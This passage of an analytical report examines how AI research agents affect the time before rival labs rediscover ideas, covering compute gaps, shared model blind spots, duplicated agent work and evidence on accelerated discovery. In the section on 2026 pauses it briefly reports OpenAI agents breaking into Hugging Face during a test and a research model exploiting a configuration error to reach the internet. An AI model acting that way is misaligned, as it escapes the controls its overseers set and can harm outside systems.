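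The leads in 2026 were shorter. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At Aschenbrenner's rate, 6 to 12 months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to only two to three times as much computing power.

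Computing power could account for most of that lead. At the fifteenfold yearly growth estimated earlier, a lab with the same ideas but a tenth of the computing power would be about ten months behind. Secret ideas are therefore unlikely to provide a large advantage.

Secret ideas could explain more of the followers' lag if the followers are getting help from the leaders' models. Epoch AI guesses that training on a stronger model's answers could cut the computing power a developer needs to a fraction of what it would otherwise be. If it cuts the need to a third, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power should be only about five months behind, and secret ideas might explain some of the remaining lag.

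Epoch AI concludes that computing power matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It expects copied ideas to help poorer labs, but not enough to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, partly because frontier labs copy ideas too. They read papers from academics and open developers, and they hire people from both groups. If every lab adopts the same improvement, the gap in computing power stays the same.

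But Aschenbrenner could still be right about the value of secrets despite the small gap. He predicted a large lead only if the labs stopped leaking, and he expected important breakthroughs to leak to China within one or two years. Rivals could have stayed close because secrets matter little or because they obtained the secrets. His argument and Epoch AI's also involve different comparisons. A lab could fall far behind an equally rich rival because it lacks one important idea, and a lab with a tenth of the computing power could be behind even if it knew every idea.

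Both arguments imply that a disclosure helps some labs much more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Another frontier lab could use a new architecture in its next large run, while a small developer might have to wait for a cheaper version or for a rival's model to learn from.

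### Did the 2026 pauses reduce the count?

Several frontier labs slowed their work in the second half of 2026. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the frontier in mid-August as "sort of paused", but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. OpenAI had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step, but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

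OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, this time for 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. Because the pause also covered internal use, it probably slowed any research that relied on those models.

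Anthropic's latest delay has not ended. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off the main training of its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

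Anthropic continues its smaller experiments during the delay, but it can't use its next large run to test ideas that only work at that scale. For those ideas, the number of labs searching falls from five to four. If all five labs search equally fast, their combined rate of discovering such ideas is a fifth lower during the delay. Over a full year, a six-week gap at one lab removes only about 2% of the five labs' search for them.

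Anthropic has also taken steps that could slow its search for longer. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are making a similar move. The company is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on the next model's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

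## Do many copies of one model search like many researchers?

A frontier lab can run thousands of copies of its best model as research agents, but they aren't thousands of independent searchers. The copies have the same parameters, so they have learned the same things from the same text. The lab usually also gives them the same instructions and priorities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 working in parallel. Each did its own web search, but all five read the same briefing, survey of earlier work and leaderboard of results before choosing what to try next.

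The copies still don't all do the same thing, because a model's output is partly random and a small difference early in a run can lead to different experiments. A thousand copies therefore search like more than one researcher, but probably like far fewer than a thousand.

### A ceiling on what one model can find

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a given model family can conceive of a particular idea at all. (A family here means the models that one company trains on much the same data.) Call this chance q. If the family can conceive of the idea, each copy has a 1% chance of hitting on it in a month. The chance that at least one of k copies finds it that month is

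q × (1 − 0.99^k)

These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier model of the rediscovery lag.

| Searchers | Chance that someone finds the idea |
|---|---|
| 1 copy | 0.3% |
| 10 copies | 3% |
| 100 copies | 19% |
| 1,000 copies | 30% |
| 1,000 copies from each of four independent families | 76% |
| 200 human groups, each with a q of 5% | over 99.9% |

The first hundred copies help a lot, and the next nine hundred add 11 percentage points. More copies after that don't help, because in the remaining 70% of cases the model family can't produce the idea. Adding other families helps more. With four families, the chance that all fail is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the chance that at least one finds the idea is 76%.

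A human group in this example is much less likely than a model family to think of the idea, but there are 200 groups and each has its own chance. Seven groups together are about as likely to think of it as one family with unlimited copies, and 28 groups are about as likely as all four families together.

The 76% assumes that the families have unrelated blind spots. They may not, since the companies train on much of the same internet text and use similar methods. Let c be the share of ideas on which all four families succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one can conceive of the idea is then

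c × 0.30 + (1 − c) × 0.76

This gives 53% when c is 0.5 and 35% when c is 0.9. When the blind spots are identical, four families are no better than one.

Human groups can share blind spots too. If half of all ideas could not occur to any group, and each group had a 10% chance of finding each of the others, a group's average chance of finding an idea would still be 5%, but 200 groups would find only half the ideas. The human crowd's advantage in the table depends on people having different training, equipment and interests. So the most important experiments are those that compare the variety of models' ideas with the variety of people's.

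### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the hypotheses of different companies' models overlap. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model answered ten times per paper. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used these lists to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical.

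On the materials papers, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for answers from different companies' models. On the biology papers, the averages were 0.76 and 0.69. Using another company's model therefore produced only slightly more varied answers than asking the same model again.

Bisht and colleagues also calculated an effective number of distinct hypotheses, which is 1 if ten answers are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. On the materials papers, ten answers from one model counted as 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten models counted as 3.6. For biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. This would put c well above zero in the blind-spot model, although a similarity score can't be converted into a value for c.

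Ten scientists asked to extend the same paper would inevitably overlap somewhat too, but this comparison between models doesn't show how much. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the similarity between the models' answers comes from training on people's judgements of answers, which earlier work found to reduce variety. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it against others, such as shared training text.

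They mention that models could also become alike if one is trained on another's output. The trained model can pick up the other's tendencies even when no single answer reveals them. If companies behind the frontier train on the leaders' answers, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing, their models may inherit the leaders' blind spots and add less to the search than we would expect from their number.

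Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI-generated ideas with papers by human authors. They combined five language models with five ways of organising a research agent and generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They measured breadth as the average distance in meaning between ideas in the same area. It was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers. Comparing ideas from different models raised the AI figure to 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap.

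That difference is smaller than the word "narrow" suggests. Part of it may come from style, since AI-written summaries tend to follow the same format whatever they propose. Four of the five models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model, fell furthest behind the human papers.

### More proposals, few more matches

The breadth of a set of ideas doesn't show whether it contains the ones people would have found. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the literature of four computer science fields up to the end of 2025, had them write research proposals, and checked how many of the ideas in 2026 papers also appeared in the proposals. For comparison, they measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another.

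With 300 proposals per field, the agents averaged 18% of this human level. For two of the six models, the researchers then raised the number of proposals to match the number of human papers, an increase of 3.8 to 17 times. Matches rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level, as the blind-spot model would predict.

None of the six models tested was among the strongest of 2026. Four were released that year and could have seen some of the papers during training, but that doesn't seem to have helped much, because the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas.

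A low match could also mean that the agents found good ideas people had overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 192 documents without knowing which came from AI. On a 0 to 100 scale of expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below their human counterparts, and proposals that matched none scored 26 points below human papers that matched no proposal. The comparison somewhat favors the human papers, because people mostly publish ideas that worked, but it gives no sign of a large stock of overlooked ideas.

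### Two agents, two minutes apart

Agents working on the same task can duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which four agents were rewriting a program that reads XML, a common file format, in low-level machine instructions. The agents could see one another's finished attempts and shared notes. Two of them started from the same version of the program and independently chose to add a check for duplicate names. They submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart and got the same score.

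Both agents noticed the overlap and recorded it. One then posted a note claiming the next feature so other agents would leave it alone. The second agent had last read the notes before the claim appeared, so it built the same feature, and the scores tied again. The second version of each feature added nothing to the team's best score.

Zhang and colleagues say that such cases don't measure how often duplication occurs. The missing features of an XML reader are also fairly obvious, so two human programmers with the same code might well have picked the same one.

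Research tasks are more open, but *ResearchGym* (2026) found a similar pattern in them. Its agents, mostly running on OpenAI's GPT-5, tried to improve on published machine-learning methods. One task was to teach a model new skills without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined the same two ingredients: a small set of added parameters for the new skill, and a penalty on changing parameters that mattered for the old ones. The agents gave their methods different names, such as ELoRA and CoSiLoRA, so the methods would have looked varied from their titles. The starting code may have influenced the agents, because it contained earlier methods that they could see and adjust.

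In other cases, copies do explore different approaches. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, ran the same agent eight times on a programming problem. The runs settled into five groups of similar solutions and mostly stayed in them. Their final scores ranged from 68 to 100. The grouping method takes the number of groups as an input, so five isn't a precise count, but the eight copies did explore more than one approach.

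### When agents vary as much as people

The best evidence against the blind-spot view comes from social science. In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same task 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

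Claude Code fitted 1,058 statistical models, Codex 359 and the human teams 342. To measure variety, the researchers recorded 174 possible choices in each model, such as which countries to include. For each pair of models, they divided the number of choices the two had in common by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The median was about 0.45 both for pairs fitted by human teams and for pairs fitted by Claude Code. Copies of one AI model therefore varied about as much as separate human teams.

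Codex was less varied, with a median of 0.70. Alizadeh and colleagues' claim that it matched human diversity is more accurate for the number of models it fitted than for how different those models were.

The two agents were also more similar to each other than to people. The median similarity was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, 0.45 between Codex and humans, and 0.38 between Claude Code and humans. A quarter of the human teams used a model that groups people by country and year, but only one of the 20 Claude Code runs and none of the Codex runs did. Claude Code usually included two measures of immigration together in its main model, which none of the 342 human models did. A field with both human and AI analysts would therefore cover more methods than a field with only one kind.

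This result is less surprising because the task was to choose among familiar statistical options. An agent can combine known options in many ways without being able to invent a new one. In terms of the blind-spot model, the experiment shows that copies spread out well over the ideas their family can conceive of, but it gives little evidence about the size of q for a new training method.

### What restores breadth?

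Asking agents for original ideas doesn't seem to be enough to make their ideas differ from one another. Every agent design that Tang and Yang tested included an instruction to produce novel ideas. Agent Laboratory had the most emphatic one, which asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the papers it started with, but also the most similar to one another.

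*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ideas for new products. When an AI agent rewrote a set of ideas to make them bolder, they became much more alike. Ideas generated in separate sessions, one per session, were also less varied than ideas generated together in one session, probably because a model can avoid repeating ideas already in its context. A lab that starts a thousand fresh copies with the same prompt may therefore get less variety than it expects. Variety improved when people chose the problems and the model had to find new solutions, although people working without AI still produced the most diverse ideas.

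Copies of one model do better when each is assigned a different direction. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says each copy got a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea. The researchers also tried nine copies without separate directions, with the same model and budget, according to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). Claw Times, a secondary source, reports that the undirected copies soon converged on self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and did substantially worse.

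In *IdeaTaste*, assigning topics to agents made their ideas much more varied but barely increased how often they matched ideas that people later published. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the diversity score for ideas in machine learning systems rose from 32% to 74%, not far from the human score of 85%. The share of human ideas it matched rose only from 1.0% to 1.4%, while the human level was 13.6%.

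A coordinator can also keep track of what others are doing. Zhang and colleagues added an advisor, a separate agent that sees all the results and assigns each worker an experiment. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens in the runs they analysed. In each of three runs on the XML task where they withheld its assignments, all three workers built the same feature at the same point.

In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the same for people who ask an AI model what to work on. In a pilot, they had a model suggest one idea for each of 24 researchers. Two pairs of researchers got near-duplicates, so 22 of the ideas were distinct. Their main system, DivAlign, writes a detailed profile of each researcher and generates several suggestions from it. It scores each suggestion on how well it fits the researcher, minus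 a penalty for similarity to the closest suggestion already given to someone else.

They tested it on 95 AI researchers and measured how similar each suggestion was to its nearest neighbour. The average similarity was 0.704 with simple profiles. Detailed profiles and multiple suggestions lowered it to 0.663, and the full system, which adds the penalty, lowered it to 0.608 with almost no loss of fit. However, a language model scored the fit, and nobody carried out the suggested research.

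Restarting agents without their earlier conversation also helps. Cai and colleagues periodically split a run into four branches that kept the files but not the conversation, then continued with the best branch. On 11 tasks with equal budgets, this raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.71, where 0 is the worst result for each task and 1 is the best. Splitting without clearing the conversation gave 0.57, and clearing without splitting gave 0.55. An agent's earlier reasoning seems to keep it near its first approach.

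Using different agent designs or models adds a little breadth. In Tang and Yang's study, ideas from different designs had a breadth of 0.572, and ideas from different models had a breadth of 0.570. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), groups of up to 16 agents answered questions by voting or debating. Mixed groups did better than larger groups of identical agents for the same amount of computing. In one comparison, 16 identical agents were right 65.3% of the time, while the best smaller group was right 65.5% of the time.

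Most of these methods help a lab reach its model's ceiling sooner but don't necessarily raise it, because the coordinator and the workers usually run on the same model. If every lab asks a similar model to list directions, the labs may also end up with similar lists. People are more likely to choose directions the model would have missed.

### Stepping on toes

Economists noticed long before AI agents that adding researchers can produce less than a proportional gain. They write research output as proportional to

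S^λ

where S is the amount of research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort gives only ten times the output. They call a λ below 1 the "stepping on toes" effect, because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way and repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises research input to the power λ in this way in its model of AI progress.

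There is little direct evidence for any particular value. The usual equation for technological progress is

g = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its current level, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth in effort must offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A.

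Suppose research effort grows three times as fast as technology. A λ of 1 and a β of 3 fit this history, but so do 0.5 and 1.5. Even 0 and 0 fit, which would mean that extra research effort makes no difference. To separate λ from β, economists need cases in which research effort changed sharply for unrelated reasons.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) makes a related criticism of a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, but the 2024 paper finds no support in their data for even a value well above zero.

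An estimate of λ that is reliable for people might still be wrong for copies of a model. When a field hires more people, the later recruits may be less able, which lowers λ, but they also bring different backgrounds, which raises it. Copies of a model are all equally able and have the same background.

The blind-spot model also has no single λ. Going from 10 to 100 copies multiplies the chance of finding the idea by 6.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.8. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.6, a λ of 0.2. Beyond 1,000 copies, λ is close to zero. A lab that measured λ with a few dozen agents could therefore badly overestimate what several thousand would achieve.

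Running an agent ten times as fast should cause less duplication than running ten at once, though it doesn't remove the ceiling either. The fast agent sees the result of each experiment before choosing the next, whereas ten simultaneous agents may all choose the same experiment.

### Ideas that models propose, and ideas they don't

The value of disclosing an idea depends on whether current models would propose it. Zhong and colleagues' study included a human-written 2026 paper on models that use only a few of their many components, called experts, for each word. Fetching experts from slower memory takes time, so the paper's solution was to retrain the router, which picks the experts, to favour those it had used recently. Qwen3.8-27B proposed almost the same thing when given access only to literature from before 2026. The model was released in August 2026 and might have seen the paper in training,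 but the idea is also a natural one to propose.

If every lab runs agents that readily suggest an idea like this, each will probably test it soon, so disclosing it would change little. The earlier lag formula gives an expected lag of under four months for four labs searching at 40 times human speed, and the lag would be shorter for an idea that agents suggest every week.

An idea that models rarely propose can take much longer to find. The agents' discovery rate is close to zero however many there are, so the search depends on people. At the earlier rate of 2% a year per group, 200 human groups would take three months on average to find the idea. If 190 of them let AI agents choose what to try, the other ten would take five years on average.

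The remaining human researchers may also start to produce more similar ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that when many researchers use the same models, the range of ideas can shrink even if each idea looks as good as before. Scoring the novelty of each idea separately can't detect this. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but that AI use reduced the range of topics studied by 4.6%.

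A new generation of models may be able to conceive of an idea that the current one can't. Suppose each family gets a new generation every six months, and each generation, including the current one, has an independent 30% chance of being able to conceive of the idea. The average wait for a model that can is then 14 months with one family, two months with four independent families, and 14 months with four families that have the same blind spots. The real waits would probably be longer because successive models from one company have a lot in common.

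Because model families share blind spots, it also matters whether a person or an AI agent found the idea. When c is a half, if a person found the idea and this is no evidence of what models can do, the chance that at least one of four families can conceive of it is 53%. If one lab's AI agent found it, the chance that at least one of the other three families can is 83%. The more alike the families are, the more one agent's success suggests that rival agents will succeed too. An idea from a lab's agents is therefore likely to have a shorter lag than an equally good idea that a person had and no model has proposed.

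Before disclosing an idea, someone could give models the public literature without it and count how often they propose it. If it never appears in 1,000 independent proposals, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate that low isn't always reassuring, since an idea with a rate of 0.1% would appear about ten times in 10,000 proposals. But a lab can test only some of its agents' proposals, and if the model that wrote them also ranks them, it may put the idea near the bottom each time.

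## How much faster do automated researchers find and test ideas?

The search speed of 40 in the earlier examples was only illustrative, and the evidence for the real figure is indirect.

### Bugs, proofs and speed records

If AI systems search much faster than people, some kinds of discovery should already be happening faster. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, which tests what AI systems can do, gathered all the dated records of public discoveries it could find and looked for a change in pace around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

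Software vulnerabilities show the sharpest change. Most publicly known flaws get a numbered entry called a CVE. The table assumes that each count continues at the same pace for the rest of 2026:

| Software | CVEs in 2025 | CVEs in 2026 | 2026 pace compared with 2025 | 2026 CVEs credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | at least 18 |
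| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI helped find most of the extra flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, but hardly any of the extra flaws in Microsoft's products. Some people may not mention that they used AI to find a flaw, and companies may also be looking harder because they fear attackers who use it.

Many of the new flaws are minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But disclosures of serious flaws have also increased. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself.

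These increases don't measure how fast each group searches. In the earlier model, the field makes M × n × s × h discoveries a year, where M is the number of ideas open to discovery. More groups looking for flaws would raise n, and a tool that finds flaws people would have missed would raise M. The total can rise elevenfold without any one group searching eleven times as fast. Spending has also gone up. In April, Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

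METR thinks mathematical discovery has probably accelerated, but can't say by how much. Combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, though the number of discoveries may not have doubled. Lists of open problems are a steadier measure, but they are short. Of the 100 problems on a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green, 13 were solved between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first eight months or so of 2026, people and AI systems resolved two more and half of another.

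AI systems still fail on most hard problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68.

METR also followed seven records of improvements in algorithms, and none showed a clear acceleration:

| Record | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
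| nanoGPT: time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025, after eight slow months | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10: time to train an image classifier | Latest accepted record cut 2.59 seconds by about 23% | Latest accepted record |
| Stockfish: strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% speed gain |
| Gurobi: speed of optimisation software | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None |
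| MIPLIB: solutions to optimisation problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize: compression of a fixed text | No record since October 2023 | None |
| Theoretical limit on the cost of multiplying matrices | Tiny improvement in 2024 | None |

The first two records are closest to the ideas in this report because they concern more efficient training. METR finds their steady pace puzzling. In January 2026, a research team reported that a simple AI method had beaten the best known result on all five optimisation problems tested.

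METR suggests several reasons why fields might differ. People may have spent more on running models to find vulnerabilities, or models may suit some problems better than others. Some records may be too patchy to show a change, and labs may be keeping their best discoveries secret.

A shortage of computing power for tests is unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 record, since a training run takes about two seconds on one chip and anyone with that chip can try thousands of ideas a day. But search can get faster while the pace of improvement stays steady, because competitors use the easiest improvements first and may have to search more every year to keep up the old pace.

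Secrecy is also a plausible explanation. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one step in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. At the threefold yearly rate of progress used earlier, a 1% saving is worth about three days of progress. Labs could have made many such gains without announcing them. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders trying to set training records may have weaker tools than the labs.

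### What the labs count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). Claude doesn't yet work at level 5 in any area Anthropic measured. The company worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

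This index measures who does the work. If Claude led every task but took as long as the people it replaced, the index would be close to its maximum and the search speed would still be 1. Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. That count measures effort, not search speed, and the agents are copies that share many blind spots.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

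If an agent did as much research in a day as a person, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research effort. With a λ of 0.5, the example value from the previous section, that would only double its output. But nobody knows how an agent's day compares with a person's. An agent can write code much faster than a person, but it can also spend hours on a mistake that a person would have noticed. In the last six months OpenAI analysed, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

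OpenAI's closest measure of search speed is the number of experiments per researcher, counting only researchers who run experiments. It reached a record high in August, but the company's computing power also grew a lot, so AI can't account for the whole increase. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

Staff estimates are more direct but less reliable. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and that their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as without it. Output may mean code or documents, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

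Faster coding also shifts the delay to other work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of what engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI can't speed up a share w of a project's time, and does the rest a times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/a)

times as fast. With w at 25% and a at 40, the project goes only 3.7 times as fast. For it to go 40 times as fast, w would have to be below 2.5%, however good the AI was.

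### Giving agents a research problem

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers.

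Both papers clearly failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

The agents understood the questions and proposed ideas that closely matched those of the human authors. But they rejected these ideas after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. They therefore rediscovered the idea quickly but did not produce a convincing test of it in six days. Labs may have made a similar mistake when weak early trials discouraged them from training models to reason.

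Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents also started with the question, and finding a good question is often part of the discovery.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found that agents did much better on problems with an automatic score. Each team of five agents tried to reduce one fault in a small model, such as flattery or deception. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, after which the agents could see the score and try again. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

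The study, partly written by Anthropic employees, doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. The agents also had more attempts. They submitted roughly 150 scored methods, or one every 19 minutes if they used the full 48 hours. At that pace, they would have made about 20 attempts after 6.4 hours, compared with about four human ideas per fault. Because the scores are noisy, the best of many is also partly due to luck.

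The speed also depended on short tests. If each had taken two weeks instead of half an hour, 20 attempts on five chips would have taken eight weeks.

Another part of the study resembles an experiment on disclosure. The researchers gave agents one of the human ideas at the start of 30 new runs, then compared these with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so an extra idea may make little difference when tests are quick and agents can find good methods by themselves. But because the agents had already found methods that beat these ideas, the result doesn't show what a much better idea would have done.

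### Waiting for experiments

Frontier labs can't test most large training ideas in half an hour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, which would multiply the companies' research labour by 900. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress were mostly between 2 and 20 times, and they stressed how unsure they were. Most thought that waiting for experiments would be the main limit.

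If 900 times the labour makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, λ is between about 0.1 and 0.44. The value for ideas alone could be higher, because AI progress also depends on computing power, which grew at its usual rate in the scenario. The interviews took place in March 2024, when researchers had much less experience of working with agents.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, and others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive progress.

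One researcher Forethought interviewed said that labs already had a backlog of experiments. OpenAI's figures fit this. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for it, though the figures don't show how valuable those uses were.

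When a lab already has more ideas than it can test, new ideas lengthen the queue without speeding up the tests. Suppose a lab can test 10 ideas a month and its researchers think of 20. If agents raise the number of new ideas to 200, the lab still tests 10, and the queue grows by 190 a month instead of 10.

Extra ideas still help if the lab can tell which are best. Suppose the gains from its ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, and it can rank them perfectly but tests only 10. With 20 ideas, the 10 it tests are each worth more than 5%, and their average gain is 7.5%. With 200, they are each worth more than 9.5%, and their average gain is 9.75%, so ten times as many ideas make the average test only 30% more valuable.

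Now suppose that someone discloses an idea worth 10%. The lab tests it in place of the weakest idea on its list for that month, so the benefit is only the difference between the two:

| Ideas the lab has each month | Weakest idea it would test | Gain from the disclosed idea |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 200 | 9.5% | 0.5 percentage points |

The lab may test the displaced idea the next month, but only by pushing out another, so the queue reduces the gain from disclosure. That gain lasts until the lab would have thought of the disclosed idea anyway.

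Real ideas are less evenly spread in quality. If a few are far better than the rest, as the transformer was, having more proposals helps more, but only if the lab recognises the good ones. Two of the people Field and colleagues interviewed thought that telling good ideas from bad would be harder for AI than producing ideas. A PhD student in the same study said there is often no way to know in advance that an idea will change the field.

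If the lab couldn't rank ideas at all, it would choose which ones to test at random. A disclosed idea would then be one of 201 candidates for ten test slots, with a 5% chance of being tested that month. But if the discloser also publishes convincing evidence that the idea works, the lab can adopt it after a brief check that uses little of its testing capacity, and gain almost the full 10%.

AI could also get more out of the same chips by catching mistakes before an experiment starts, stopping hopeless runs early or testing ideas on smaller models. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much this would help. One expected smaller experiments to make experimental work ten times as fast, and another expected a gain of 15 to 20%.

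AI can speed up small experiments the most, because writing their code usually takes longer than running it. This fits the earlier expectation that automation will help most where tests need little compute. But small experiments can't replace all large ones. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

### When machines find the same thing

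Cases where AI makes the same discovery more than once would be more direct evidence of the lag. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a case from quantum cryptography. A graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two cryptographers from the University of California system applied GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to the same problem in different ways and submitted their papers three hours apart.

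The two groups appear to have chosen the problem separately, but they used the same model, so this isn't evidence that two different AI systems would find the same proof. The three hours between the submissions may understate the time between the proofs, because researchers who hear of a rival often hurry to submit.

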